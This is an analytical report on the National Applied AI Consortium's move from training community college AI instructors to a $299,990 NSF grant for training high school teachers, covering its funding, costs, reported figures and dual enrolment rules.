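# The National Applied AI Consortium's expansion into high schools

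## The consortium and its work with community colleges

In May 2026 the National Applied AI Consortium (NAAIC) announced that it would extend its work from community colleges to high schools. Kelly (2026) reported in June, in *NAAIC Expands AI Workforce Development Efforts to High Schools*, that the consortium plans to use a $299,990 grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to offer free training to more than 600 high school teachers.

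NAAIC trains people who teach AI and does not teach students itself. Three community college systems lead it: Miami Dade College in Florida, Houston City College in Texas (Houston Community College when the consortium began) and the Maricopa Community Colleges in Arizona. A community college is a public college that mainly awards two-year associate degrees and shorter certificates. Nearly half of US states also let their community colleges award applied bachelor's degrees, according to *Community Colleges Unite to Scale AI Workforce Education* (2024), an article from the think tank New America. The Computing Research Association's *The Role of Community Colleges in Expanding Capacity in Undergraduate AI Education* (2026) estimates that the country has more than 1,000 public community colleges, which educate nearly half of its undergraduates. Their students include people who plan to transfer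 to a university, high school students taking early college courses, and workers who want new skills or a new job.

Career and technical education (CTE) is the American term for high school and college courses that prepare students for particular occupations. A high school student who takes a college course for credit is in dual enrolment. An industry credential is a certificate from a company or trade body showing that the holder completed its course or passed its test. For example, a student can earn one by passing Microsoft's AI-900 exam, which covers the basics of AI on the company's Azure cloud service. An industry credential is separate from a degree, and the issuer decides what the holder has to know.

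### Why three colleges founded it

NSF is the federal agency that pays for research and education in science and engineering. Its Advanced Technological Education (ATE) programme pays for the training of technicians at two-year colleges and supports national centres that give other colleges curricula, teacher training and advice. Miami Dade once received that help itself. In *Community Colleges Are Training the Applied AI Workforce*, Delgado Fornaguera (2026) recalls that when he set out a decade ago to build a cybersecurity degree there, he found that the fastest route was to learn from colleges that already had one. Two ATE centres, in Maryland and Washington State, offered curricula, training and mentoring. Within three years Miami Dade had ATE money of its own, an associate degree in cybersecurity and a National Security Agency designation for its programmes. Antonio Delgado Fornaguera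 is now a vice president of the college, and he founded and leads NAAIC, so his article is the fullest account of the consortium, but he has a stake in it.

By the early 2020s all three colleges had AI programmes, and other colleges kept asking them for site visits, course materials and advice on training teachers. The three colleges went back to ATE with a plan for a national hub. On 5 August 2024 Miami Dade College (2024) announced an award of $2.8 million, which NSF said would strengthen "ethical and responsible" AI education at two-year institutions nationwide. According to Miami Dade College's *National Applied Artificial Intelligence Consortium*, work began on 1 October 2024 and was planned to last three years. Delgado Fornaguera and Eduardo Salcedo, who teaches AI at Miami Dade, lead the project with G. Raymond Brown of Houston and Habib Matar of Maricopa.

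Miami Dade justified the grant by citing a critical shortage of people who can apply AI to practical problems. Chandler-Gilbert Community College's *MCCCD Joins the National Applied Artificial Intelligence Consortium* (2024) added that few two-year colleges had AI programmes with qualified instructors. Neither college gave a figure for the shortage it described, and the size of the one Miami Dade cited is open to question. Community College Daily's *ATE on AI* reports that Aaron Burciaga, an AI executive on the consortium's employer panel, told a conference of ATE grant holders that only about 8% of the workforce would be AI scientists or "AI juniors". He based the figure on his own company's experience.

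The claim that colleges lack teachers is easier to believe. Miami Dade had one of the country's first undergraduate degrees in applied AI but not enough staff to teach its courses until a local foundation helped pay for seven full-time teachers and more than 20 part-time ones. The Computing Research Association still listed hiring among the colleges' problems in July 2026. A good candidate needs technical expertise, industry experience and the ability to teach, and colleges have to offer competitive salaries to hire and keep such people. Most of NAAIC's work is retraining teachers whom colleges already employ, which avoids some of the competition for new hires.

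### From the employer panel to the classroom

The consortium first convenes a panel of employers, the Business and Industry Leadership Team (BILT), whose members name the knowledge and skills that a graduate of a two-year AI programme should have. Ann Beheler, who runs the meetings, devised the method at Collin College in Texas in the early 2000s, after the dot-com crash left the college's IT programme in need of repair. According to The Job's *Industry-Led Education*, teachers bring a list of skills, employers rate them, and the faculty work the top-rated ones into their courses. An ordinary advisory committee instead reviews a curriculum that the college has already written. Beheler's method takes a lot of staff time and money, which is partly why few colleges use it.

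Miami Dade had already tried the method on its own AI courses. The college asked its panel what entry-level staff would need over the next one to three years. One member replied that employers needed people who could work with data, test outputs and document decisions, and that not every recruit had to build models from scratch. The college later added mathematics and programming prerequisites to its machine learning course, based on the panel's advice and its own experience of where students struggled. The introductory course stayed open to anyone. The national panel has contributed to a more general framework of knowledge, skills and abilities for an associate degree in applied AI. NAAIC's *Community of Practice* put the finished version on the agenda of an online faculty meeting scheduled for 26 September 2025.

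How well the panel represents employers depends on its members. NAAIC's *National AI Business Industry Leadership Team (BILT)* lists 20, including people from Microsoft, Intel, Lenovo and Cloudflare. Beheler wants first-line hiring managers and senior technical experts to lead such panels. This one has engineers from Intel and Cloudflare, but six of the 20 members are founders or chief executives, and most members come from firms that sell technology or advice about it. The Computing Research Association expects AI technicians to work in hospitals and logistics hubs, among other places, but the list includes no one from either. Colleges can make up for this with local panels, and the consortium's mentoring includes help setting them up.

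A college that wants to start an AI programme can apply for a mentor, who works with it for one academic year. NAAIC's *AI Mentorship* requires one faculty member and one senior administrator to support the application, and the college must run at least one AI course before the mentorship ends. The college gets early access to training, a travel stipend for the annual summit and direct help from the company partners. Mentors advise on where in the college the programme should sit, how to adapt other colleges' materials and how to recruit students. At Moraine Park, a technical college in Wisconsin, the college's two representatives meet their mentor every month. Michelle Weghorst, a dean at Illinois Central College, wrote in a testimonial for NAAIC that the advice had helped with marketing and recruitment and had led the college to form its own employer panel.

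The consortium had mentored 16 colleges by the summer of 2026. Delgado Fornaguera says three problems slow them down: too few teachers who know AI, internal disputes over whether the subject belongs to computer science, business or engineering, and state approval processes that move more slowly than the technology. A mentor can help with the first two, but the states control the approval processes.

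Far more educators come to the consortium for short courses, which technology companies supply free. Delgado Fornaguera described what each company provides in *Building the Future of AI*, an ATE Impacts interview from November 2024. Intel has more than 1,000 hours of ready-made course content, with quizzes and lab work. Microsoft runs bootcamps for faculty, and 200 people took one that month to prepare to teach the AI-900 material. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers a curriculum that leads towards its own certifications, and Google lets colleges use its career certificates for free. One instructor at Pasadena City College took four AWS sessions, received a voucher for the company's AI Practitioner exam and completed it.

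Colleges gain a lot from this because applied AI had no textbooks when Miami Dade began writing its courses. The companies gain too, because students learn on their products. The employer panel includes some of the same companies, so it may not be an effective check on that.

Faculty can use a shared library, which held more than 50 resources by NAAIC's count in May 2026. In one assignment from the introductory course, students compare how different prompts change a model's recommendation, then write down which prompt they used and why. Teachers at different colleges keep in touch through quarterly online meetings and the annual summit. More than 500 people came to the summit at Miami Dade.

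### Google.org's gift and the consortium's numbers

In October 2025 Google.org, Google's philanthropic programme, gave $2 million to expand this work. NAAIC's *Google.org Awards $2 Million to the National Applied AI Consortium* listed the uses as more mentoring, the 2026 summit, and professional certifications for educators in community colleges and K-12 schools (kindergarten to the end of high school). The move towards schools was under way before the 2026 grant. NSF was also already funding a $2 million project, Maricopa Community Colleges' *AI Entry Pathways*, to bring high school students and adults into community college AI degrees. Some of Google.org's money goes towards Google's own courses. The first offering under the gift was the company's Generative AI Leader training, according to Virginia Community College System's *Free Training and Certification from the National Applied AI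 Consortium (NAAIC)*, and Miami Dade College (2025) named a second Google course, for educators.

The consortium published its first-year totals with the news of the gift, along with targets for 2027. Its leaders have raised the totals since.

| Date | Educators trained | Institutions | Students | Students per educator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | over 200 | 100 | not given | – | ATE Impacts |
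| October 2025 | 1,056 | 321 | over 31,000 | 29 | Miami Dade College |
| May 2026 | about 2,000 | 440 | over 50,000 | 25 | NAAIC |
| Summer 2026 | over 3,000 | 550 | "tens of thousands" | – | Delgado Fornaguera |
| Target for 2027 | 10,000 | not given | 1,000,000 | 100 | NAAIC |

The two newest counts conflict. Delgado Fornaguera writes that NAAIC trained more than 3,000 people in 18 months, a period ending around April 2026, but the consortium's home page still showed 2,000 in late May. The page may have been out of date. Both 2026 totals also include other staff, whereas the October 2025 total was for faculty.

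"Trained" also covers a wide range of effort. The 200 people in the first count had attended "training or convenings", and the consortium's calendar for May 2026 mixed a course on prompting with information sessions about company products. NAAIC put its first-year training at more than 10,000 hours, which is nine or ten hours each if it is the sum of everyone's hours. An AWS case study gives some idea of how participation falls as the commitment grows. The consortium had signed up more than 300 colleges in its first year, and 94 used the AWS resources; 276 faculty went to information sessions, and AWS connected 134 with training for its AI Practitioner exam. Some of the 3,000 will have rebuilt a course around what they learned and others will have sat through a webinar, but the total doesn't show how many did each.

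The student figures are less reliable. NAAIC labels its 50,000 "Estimated Students Impacted" but does not explain how it made the estimate or define "impacted", which could mean taking a full course in machine learning or a single lesson from someone who had attended a bootcamp. The rounded figures work out to 31 students per educator in October 2025 (29 using the exact count) and 25 in May 2026. Both are about the size of one class, so the consortium may be counting one class per educator, though this is a guess. The AWS student figure may also have been calculated by multiplying the number of faculty by a fixed amount, since 134 faculty and 6,700 students prepared for certification is exactly 50 students per faculty member, and a head count would rarely give such a round ratio.

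The student estimate has not kept pace with the training either. Penprase's *How Community Colleges Are Becoming America's AI Talent Engine*, a summary of an article from January 2026, says Delgado Fornaguera was already citing 50,000 students after 15 months of work. The home page gave the same number in May.

The 2027 target is a very large jump from these figures. It assumes 100 students per educator, four times the ratio of May 2026. Starting from the May totals, the next 8,000 educators would have to bring in 950,000 students, or nearly 120 each. An instructor with four classes of 25 does teach 100 students in a term, but the target assumes that nearly everyone who takes the training will use it in every class. Delgado Fornaguera has also told AWS that the consortium wanted to train 50,000 faculty in the next two to three years, in which case each would need to reach only 20 students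 to make the same million. Because the two plans differ fivefold in the number of teachers needed, the million looks more like an aspiration than a projection. The consortium also wants to see 250 new AI programmes by 2027. Only 16 colleges have had a mentor so far, though colleges can start a programme without one.

Nobody outside the consortium appears to have published an evaluation of its work. The closest is a Computing Research Association report, which calls the consortium's way of training teachers "essential" and repeats the figures of 2,000 faculty and 50,000 students. But Delgado Fornaguera co-wrote the report with six others. It came out of a workshop session with ten participants, and its passage on NAAIC cites only the consortium's website. New America, which was friendly to the project and had Delgado Fornaguera as a fellow, cautioned at the launch that community college AI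 programmes needed more work to ensure they were good and led to gainful employment. Delgado Fornaguera does not claim to have shown this yet for the colleges in the network. His 2026 article describes measuring how many students complete credentials, find jobs and earn more as part of "the next step".

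## The 2026 grant for training high school teachers

NAAIC announced the high school grant in a press release on 26 May 2026. Kelly's article in THE Journal, an education technology magazine, followed on 15 June and added nothing to the release. Neither gives much detail about what the teachers will do. NSF's abstract for the grant, titled *EAGER: National AI Entry Pathways*, is more precise, and the grant-search site OpenGrants carries a copy. Award 2619119 gives $299,990 to Miami Dade College. The principal investigator, who is responsible to NSF for the project, is Delgado Fornaguera (listed as "Antonio Delgado"). The grant is easily confused with the consortium's AI Entry Pathways project, which has an older, separate grant of $2 million.

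### What the grant should produce

According to the abstract, most high school teachers are not ready to teach AI, good training is hard to find, and teachers face "an overwhelming flood of disconnected materials". The main remedy is a National AI Teacher Academy, which will give at least 600 teachers of computer science or CTE subjects a year of structured training. They have to be "credentialed", which presumably means they already hold a state teaching licence. The academy should help them earn industry credentials in AI and then bring new AI content into their classrooms. The consortium will also build a free online repository of ready-to-use teaching materials and a community of practice with regular meetings and a monthly newsletter.

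NAAIC's release is less specific than the abstract. It mentions "free professional development opportunities" for more than 600 high school teachers, but doesn't mention an academy, a minimum length or any restriction on what the teachers teach. Its count could therefore include teachers the abstract would exclude, such as a French teacher who took a one-day workshop.

The abstract's only numerical target is to train 600 teachers. There is no target for how many finish the year, earn a credential or teach anything new afterwards. In the release, Amy Rubinson, the consortium's director for K-12 AI, expects the teachers to motivate "thousands of students to pursue AI college pathways". Two thousand students would be only three or four per teacher, but neither NAAIC nor NSF explains how anyone would count students who choose a college course because of a teacher.

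The first courses look more like separate options than a single year-long academy. MeriTalk SLG, a news site about technology in state and local government, reported that six organisations would supply free training in the summer and autumn of 2026. The courses with listed dates run from early July to mid-December. The longest takes three months, and the shortest are eight-hour online sessions. NAAIC may intend teachers to combine several courses and stay in the community of practice between them. That would be a reasonable way to fill a year, but less so if every teacher who takes one short course is counted as a graduate of the academy.

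The course from CompTIA, a company that sells IT certifications, has 100 places in its first cohort, a sixth of the target. NAAIC says the course is meant to help teachers fit AI concepts into courses they already teach, whereas the promise in the abstract is "new AI course content". Adding a lesson to an existing business class is quicker than arranging a new unit or course, but students would get much less from it.

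The abstract uses the word "curates" to describe the work on the repository. Curation matters because, if teachers already have too many disconnected materials, another collection could make the problem worse. Somebody has to test the lessons, leave out the weak ones and put the rest in an order teachers can follow. The consortium has some experience with this from its library for college faculty, but NSF is also funding other collections. Under NSF's *EAGER: Teaching AI in Advanced Placement Computer Science A*, for example, the University of Illinois is writing AI materials for a college-level programming course offered in high schools, and will publish them on its own website and in other repositories.

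The community of practice may matter more than its newsletter suggests. Six hundred teachers is an average of 12 per state, so most participants will have no colleague nearby who is taking the same training. NAAIC told MeriTalk SLG that teachers would use the community to share resources and discuss how to apply what they had learned. They could also ask for help there months after a summer course has ended.

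The grant probably ends on 31 January 2028. OpenGrants lists that date as a "deadline", but NSF has already awarded the money, so it isn't a deadline for applications. The same site gives a deadline of 30 September 2027 for NSF's *Collaborative Research: EAGER: Districts Helping Districts*. That grant's abstract describes a 16-month project, which would end on that date if it started on 1 June 2026. Grants of this type can last at most two years, so if the consortium's grant ends in January 2028, it can't have begun before February 2026.

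That leaves enough time for a year-long academy, but little time afterwards. A teacher who starts in September 2026 would finish in September 2027, leaving the consortium one autumn term to find out what had changed in the classroom. A second year-long group would have to start by January 2027.

### From an executive order to an award

The policy behind the grant is Executive Order 14277, "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth", which President Trump issued on 23 April 2025. NSF responded by creating a research programme called STEM K-12 and issuing two "Dear Colleague Letters", which are public notices that invite funding requests on a particular subject. HigherGov's *NSF STEM K-12* (2025) dates the programme to 22 August 2025.

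According to CADRE's *NSF Restructures DRL Funding Programs and Will Host Informational Webinar* (2025), NSF expected to spend about $30 million through STEM K-12 but closed several older education programmes at the same time, so not all of this was extra money for schools. The closed programmes included CSforAll, which had supported computer science in schools, and DRK-12, the research programme that CADRE served.

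The abstract for the consortium's award cites a Dear Colleague Letter by number, NSF 25-035. This is almost certainly NSF's *Expanding K-12 Resources For AI Education*, because the abstract of the Illinois project uses that letter's wording to describe 25-035. In the letter, NSF invited its existing grantees to request more money to "refine, scale, evaluate, and/or implement established K-12 activities". It listed four themes: teacher training, teaching materials, classroom technology, and networks that connect educators. The consortium's academy, repository and community of practice fit all of these except classroom technology.

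NSF also gave priority to work that could reach classrooms within 12 months. It wanted materials that teachers could use "out of the box", without continuing help from technical staff. It accepted teacher training that either added AI content to existing lessons or created new courses, so the CompTIA course would satisfy the letter even if it falls short of what the abstract describes.

NSF published two other letters that are easy to confuse with this one. *ExLENT and ATE Supplement Opportunity* offered holders of ATE grants extra money for AI courses, dual enrolment and certificates for high school students. (ExLENT is an NSF programme for hands-on training in new technologies.) Projects had to include community colleges, high schools and companies, which fits the consortium's partners well. Supplements were limited to 20% of the original grant. For the consortium's $2.8 million founding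 grant from ATE, that would have been $560,000, nearly twice what it received for the academy. *Supplemental Funding Requests to Support K-12 Artificial Intelligence Teams* covered teams entering the Presidential AI Challenge. The consortium's abstract mentions neither opportunity.

NSF 25-035 offered supplements, which add money to an existing grant, but award 2619119 is a new grant with its own number. The consortium did not get unusual treatment, because two other projects whose abstracts cite 25-035 also received new grants, both EAGER awards. These are the Illinois project and the 16-month project, which the non-profit Digital Promise is running with the public schools of Broward County, Florida. NSF may have found it easier to pay for some of this work through separate grants, though that is a guess.

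### An exploratory grant for a "proven" model

EAGER grants support early work on "untested, but potentially transformative, research ideas or approaches", according to Lesiecki's *EArly-concept Grants for Exploratory Research (EAGER) at NSF*, a flyer for a webinar by the leader of a large ATE project. Such work may carry a high risk of failure because, for instance, it takes a radically different approach or brings in expertise new to the field.

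The application process is short. A researcher normally first asks a programme officer, the NSF employee who manages grants in that area, whether the idea fits, and then submits a proposal. The programme officer decides after a review inside NSF. No outside experts read the proposal, whereas NSF requires at least two reviewers for ordinary full proposals. The grant can run for up to two years, and the sum has to include indirect costs, which are the college's overheads for things like buildings and accounting.

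Internal review makes sense for small grants and new ideas, since outside reviewers take time and may be wary of anything unfamiliar. It also makes the award weak evidence that the training is good. The abstract ends with a statement that the project deserved support under NSF's criteria of intellectual merit and broader impacts, but the Illinois and Digital Promise abstracts end with the same sentence, so it is standard wording.

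NSF once limited EAGER proposals to $300,000. Its *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the limit to $400,000 for awards from 8 December 2025 onwards. If the consortium's project began in February 2026 or later, the higher limit almost certainly applied. The award was close only to the old limit, though NationGraph's unsigned article *Florida initiative to train 600 high school teachers in AI education* calls it "essentially the ceiling" for an EAGER grant.

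The consortium's budget was $10 short of $300,000, perhaps because the applicants wrote it before the limit rose. Or they may have followed the 25-035 letter, in which NSF capped requests at 20% of the original grant, up to a maximum of $300,000. Twenty per cent of the consortium's founding grant is $560,000, and 20% of the AI Entry Pathways grant is $400,000, so the $300,000 maximum would have applied to both. Either way, the applicants seem to have based their budget on a funding limit rather than on the cost of training 600 teachers.

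A bigger problem is the abstract's claim that the project builds on "a proven teacher-training model", because EAGER grants are meant for untested ideas. The abstract doesn't name the model or cite any results from it. The model could be the consortium's training for college faculty, which nobody outside the consortium appears to have evaluated. It could also be the AI Entry Pathways project, which Miami Dade College lists with the same principal investigator. That project began only in 2025, so there was little time to test it before this award.

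The best reply is that NSF asked for established activities in its 25-035 letter. It wanted to expand existing projects quickly, and an EAGER grant was a quick way to fund them. On this view, the word "proven" reflects that request, and the EAGER label shows only which funding process NSF used. The Digital Promise award supports this reading because it also extends an existing programme, Broward County's programme for teaching computational thinking. NSF had also used EAGER grants for teacher training before it published the letter. In July 2025, it began *EAGER: Data Science + Artificial Intelligence National PD Week*, a $299,709 project to train high school teachers in several subjects.

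This explains the choice of grant, but it doesn't supply the missing proof. A better case for the project would be that the consortium has experience training college instructors and that its approach is untested with high school teachers across the country. The approach may not transfer, because a high school teacher may have to fit AI into a course on another subject, whereas a college instructor who retrains in AI may have a whole AI degree to teach in. NationGraph similarly describes the grant as a trial before NSF commits larger sums.

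However, neither NSF nor NAAIC describes a trial, and the abstract of the consortium's grant contains no research question or plan to collect data. The other EAGER projects have stated research aims. The Illinois team will ask which AI topics interest students and teachers, what students already know that lessons could build on, and how to improve the materials. Digital Promise has three research questions and will collect surveys, interviews, classroom observations and students' work. The organisers of the 2025 training week planned to investigate which strategies are best for expanding teacher training. The consortium's grant is larger than any of these projects' grants, though it exceeds the one for the training week by only a few hundred dollars.

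An abstract is only a summary, so the full proposal may have an evaluation plan. NSF reminded applicants in the 25-035 letter that every proposal should include a way to assess success. But a count of teachers and credentials might meet that requirement without showing whether the model works.

### What $500 per teacher can buy

The $299,990 grant works out to about $500 for each of 600 teachers, including overheads. If Miami Dade charged overheads at 25% of its direct costs, about $400 per teacher would be left. That money also has to cover the repository, the meetings and the newsletter. A single coordinator who cost $100,000 a year in pay and benefits would use a third of the grant in one year.

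Other NSF projects have far more to spend on each teacher. The University of Illinois has $134,000 to support 130 teachers. NSF gave the Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA), a professional body, $11 million to train 2,500 to 3,000 teachers over two years. NSF's *AI for All* has the most per teacher of the three, with $1 million for the University of Virginia to train 20. These teachers take a 14-week course in programming and machine learning, then teach a 14-week programme to their own students.

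| Recipient | Award | Teachers | Award per teacher | Other work in the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami Dade College, for NAAIC | $299,990 | at least 600 | $500 or less | Repository and community of practice |
| University of Illinois | $134,000 | 130 | about $1,030 | New course materials and research on them |
| CSTA | $11 million | 2,500–3,000 | about $3,700–$4,400 | Support through state and local networks, and research |
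| University of Virginia | $1 million | 20 | $50,000 | Teaching for students over three years |

These projects do not all cover the same work. Virginia's figure includes a lot of work with students, and Illinois has to write new materials. CSTA's project is the closest match to the consortium's because it also trains large numbers of school teachers and supports them afterwards, but it costs between seven and nine times as much per teacher. Part of the difference comes from CSTA's research and its intensive summer training in at least nine states, whereas NationGraph describes the consortium's academy as virtual. Online teaching saves on travel and rooms, but those savings would have to be very large to explain a gap of that size.

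The partners' free courses probably close most of the gap. CompTIA, for instance, is giving teachers 50 hours of digital course material and a credential. If partners provide the teaching, the consortium only has to pay for finding teachers, directing them to suitable courses, maintaining the repository and running the community. Three hundred thousand dollars could plausibly cover that work for a year or two. Some of Google.org's $2 million gift is also for certifying school teachers, and the AI Entry Pathways project may share staff or materials with the new one. NAAIC's release and NSF's abstract don't show how the costs are divided among these sources.

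Teachers will pay no fee for the training, but they will have to do it in their own time unless their school districts pay them. Even if the consortium spent the entire grant on paying 600 teachers to complete CompTIA's 50 hours, the teachers would earn only $10 an hour. Those who volunteer for this in July are likely to be unusually keen on AI already, so good results from them would not show that the same courses would work for teachers sent by their principals.

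Shared funding also makes the grant's effect hard to isolate. A teacher could take CompTIA's course, earn a certificate paid for by Google.org and attend one of the academy's online meetings, and each funder could count that teacher in its total. The effect of the NSF money would depend on whether the teacher would have found the courses without the consortium, and whether the year of support afterwards led to teaching that would not otherwise have happened.

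The student total could grow even more easily. NSF assumes that each teacher in the CSTA project will reach 200 students and calls this conservative. At that rate, NAAIC's 600 teachers would reach 120,000 students, at a cost to NSF of $2.50 per student. NAAIC has so far promised to reach only "thousands" of students.

Reliance on suppliers also affects what happens after the grant ends. According to the abstract, the project will provide "sustainable pathways for continued growth beyond the project period". The repository could stay online cheaply, but training new groups of teachers would require the suppliers to keep offering free courses. A company that sells certifications has a commercial reason to do so as long as the teachers it trains bring in students who take its exams. It has less reason to support teachers in schools that can't afford the exam fees.

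## The earlier project with high schools

NAAIC's leaders had been planning work with high schools for at least 20 months before its release about the 2026 grant, although the release said that "until now" the consortium had focused on pathways into AI jobs through community colleges. On 12 September 2024, Miami Dade College (2024) announced a $2 million NSF grant for AI Entry Pathways (award 2433939), a project due to start in January 2025. The same three colleges planned to run the project under the consortium and promised an academy for high school teachers.

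The release is fair if "focused" refers to where students were meant to end up. AI Entry Pathways treats high schools mainly as a source of students for two-year AI degrees. Its money came from a programme for undergraduate computing. The National Science Foundation told computer scientists in late 2024 that the project would design "scalable entry points" for high school students and adults. Jamison (2024) reports in *NSF Allocates Funds for EducateAI to Help Develop Future AI Workforce* that it was one of five projects that shared about $8 million. It received roughly a quarter of the total.

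### Four aims and one named school district

The first aim was to write a framework to help high school students prepare for a two-year AI degree. The consortium's framework for the associate degree describes what graduates should be able to do. A high school framework would have to specify what students need before they start the degree, such as how much algebra they should know and whether they should have learned any programming.

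The second was the AI Teacher Academy, which would train high school teachers to prepare students for further study and careers in AI. That could mean teaching AI or mostly advising students on courses and jobs. The 2026 grant is more demanding on this point, since it includes a commitment to new AI content in classrooms.

The colleges also planned to run camps and dual enrolment courses for high school students, and to support adults who joined two-year AI programmes. Adults were already enrolling at Miami Dade, whose president, Madeline Pumariega, wrote that 60% of the students taking its AI courses in 2023–24 were 26 or older and 24% were 41 or older. At most 40% can have been of the usual college age, so high schools were the more obvious place to look for new students. These figures also give the project a baseline. If the high school work succeeds, the number of younger students on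 AI courses should rise, though their share might not if adult numbers grow too.

Miami Dade said a network of school districts had joined the project but named only its local district, Miami-Dade County Public Schools. The district's superintendent, Jose Dotres, expected its CTE teachers to work with college faculty and industry experts. Staples reported in *MDC Creates Consortium To Expand AI Education Nationwide*, an article for the college's student newspaper, that the grant would pay for developing courses and materials.

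### What the colleges have delivered

The camps are the best-documented part of the project. Miami Dade College (2025) advertised a free, NSF-funded AI camp for students aged 14 to 17 on three campuses from 9 to 13 June 2025. The camp returned in 2026, with a week each at the North, Homestead and Kendall campuses between June and August. According to Miami Dade College's *AI Tools Summer Camp*, students needed no experience of AI or coding. They attended from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., or 30 hours over the week including lunch, and worked on demonstrations and small projects.

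Neither announcement gives the number of the NSF award. AI Entry Pathways probably funded the camps, because its plans included camps of this kind and the first was held five months after the project was due to start. The college has not published how many students attended or what they did next. Any attendance total should exclude a separate free course, described in Miami Dade College's *2025 AI Bootcamp*, which the Mark Cuban Foundation ran with the college on three Saturdays that November.

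It is harder to tell how much of this was new. In June 2024 Miami Dade College was already offering the same age group free week-long technology camps, as well as dual enrolment in subjects such as cloud computing and data analytics, though it did not list AI among those subjects. However, the college's *AI Center*, a page written before November 2024, mentions yearly AI camps for high school students and free college credit in AI for pupils of the local district. An earlier NSF grant of nearly $1 million had paid the college to develop AI courses and a certificate. The new project may have added places, campuses or schools to what the college already offered.

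There is much less evidence of progress on the other aims. The high school framework does not appear to be public. In May 2025, Maricopa Community Colleges' project page listed the four aims and the team members, but no results. In November 2025, Miami Dade College's version still described the project as "set to start in January 2025", so the lack of results may only mean that nobody has updated the pages.

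The colleges also do not appear to have announced a first group of academy teachers, a curriculum for them or a count of those who finished. The earliest dated group of high school teachers is the 2026 one that NAAIC called "inaugural". That was the first group in its partnership with CompTIA, so an earlier group could have trained with someone else. At Maricopa, Chandler-Gilbert Community College advertised *AI Summit Dual Enrollment*, a six-hour event on 1 March 2025 for high school teachers of dual enrolment courses. The programme included classroom uses of AI, saving time on administration and introducing students to machine learning. The college did not name a funder, and a single day of training falls far short of an academy. Houston does not appear to have published anything comparable.

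The "proven" model in the 2026 grant is probably the one used in this earlier project. The new award has nearly the same name and also pays for a teacher academy, so NSF is apparently funding a national version of the project. But no public evaluation, test result or completion rate supports the word "proven". The project team may have better evidence in its annual reports to NSF, which the agency does not normally publish.

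### One course from high school to college

The dual enrolment part of the route is easier to follow, because Florida sets detailed rules for it and Miami Dade offers an AI course. This introductory course, AI Thinking (CAI1001C), is among the dual enrolment courses at Young Men's Preparatory Academy, a public school for boys in Miami. According to Miami Dade College's *Young Men's Preparatory Academy*, a library guide for those courses, students learn to prepare data, train a model and use it to make predictions. They also learn the difference between supervised learning, where the training examples include the right answers, and unsupervised learning, where the model is trained to find patterns without them. The college recommends an earlier computing course and a mathematics course, but requires neither.

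To qualify for the scheme, students in grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18) need a grade point average of at least 3.0 out of 4, about a B, and evidence that they are ready for college work in communication and mathematics, according to Miami Dade College's *Dual Enrollment*. Under the college's *Dual Enrollment Guide / Frequently Asked Questions*, high school students with an average of 2.5 can also take up to 12 credits before they have to show that they are ready. The college's standard agreement with schools accepts the lower average only for "certain courses", so students with that average may not be able to take AI Thinking.

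Under that agreement, Miami Dade College also requires permission from a parent, the school counsellor and the principal, and the student must have said they intend to take a degree. The school checks the student's test scores and past courses before approving the choice in an online portal, and the college then registers the student. To stay in the scheme, students need at least a C in their college courses and a high school average of at least 3.0. Enrolling carries some risk, since the college grade goes on the high school transcript.

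Either a college instructor or a high school teacher can teach the class. A high school teacher needs a master's degree in the subject, or a master's in another subject plus at least 18 graduate credits in the one being taught. A college dean has to approve the teacher in writing, and someone from the college observes a class at least once a year. Florida Statutes' *Dual enrollment programs* (2025) requires the same standard of work as on campus and a final assessment supplied by the college.

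A teacher academy can't remove this barrier for most teachers, because fifty hours of CompTIA material and an industry credential do not replace 18 graduate credits. A newly trained teacher might run a good AI unit in an ordinary class and still be unable to teach AI Thinking for college credit. To increase dual enrolment, the consortium would also need college instructors who can visit schools, or teachers who already have the right degree.

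Students pay nothing for tuition, registration, laboratory fees or course materials. The cost to the school district depends on where the class meets and who teaches it:

| Where and when | Instructor | What the district pays the college |
|---|---|---|
| College campus, autumn or spring | College | Standard tuition for each credit |
| High school, autumn or spring | College | $3,500 per course |
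| High school | High school | No fee, but the district pays its own teacher |
| Summer | Usually college | Nothing; the state pays if it has set aside the money |

The $3,500 comes from an agreement that refers to 2023–24, so the current price may differ. Classes must have between 10 and 49 students, so the cost per student ranges from $71 to $350. The same document gives a state rate of $71.98 per credit for private schools. If the district also pays that rate, sending one student to the campus for a three-credit course costs about $216, and hiring a visiting instructor becomes cheaper once 17 students sign up. A small school with only a few interested students would do better to send them to the campus, if they can get there. Using a qualified teacher the school already employs is the cheapest option, but those teachers may be the hardest to find.

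A student who passes gets credit towards both high school graduation and a college programme. AI Thinking is one of three courses in Miami Dade College's nine-credit AI Awareness certificate, so the student arrives at college with a third of the certificate done. The credit can also count elsewhere, because Florida's public colleges share a course numbering system. Broward College, in the next county, lists AI Thinking (CAI1001C) as a three-credit course in its applied AI associate degree, whose listed courses total 60 credits.

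Schools can't easily offer much more than this on their own premises. Under Miami Dade's agreement, the college courses offered at one school over three years can't make up more than 24% of a certificate or degree unless the college's accreditor approves. If the agreement is read literally, AI Thinking alone exceeds that limit for the nine-credit certificate. For a 60-credit degree, the limit allows four three-credit courses. To get further through an AI degree, students would have to take classes on campus or online, or wait until they left school.

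The credit is less useful to a student who later chooses another subject. A future nurse might be able to count AI Thinking as an elective, whereas English composition would probably meet a degree requirement. Florida requires schools to tell families before enrolment how a course may count, which especially helps in such cases.

### Why dual enrolment students do better

Students who take college courses in high school are more likely to go to college and finish a degree. *Taking College Courses in High School* (Struhl and Vargas, 2012) compared about 16,500 dual enrolment students in Texas with the same number of similar students who had taken no such courses. It reported that the dual enrolment students were 2.2 times more likely to enrol in a Texas college and 1.7 times more likely to complete a degree.

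Such a comparison probably exaggerates the courses' effect, because Miami Dade's entry rules favour students who were already likely to go to college. Its dual enrolment students have good grades, supportive adults around them and a stated plan to take a degree, so most would have gone anyway. If 85 of every 100 such students go to college whether or not they take AI Thinking, and 60 of every 100 other students do, the college could report a gap of 25 percentage points even though the course had changed nothing.

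Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing students with similar grades and family backgrounds, as Struhl and Vargas did. But they can't match students on things missing from the records, such as ambition or a parent willing to drive across Miami for an evening class. Those differences may be why one student signed up and another with the same grades didn't.

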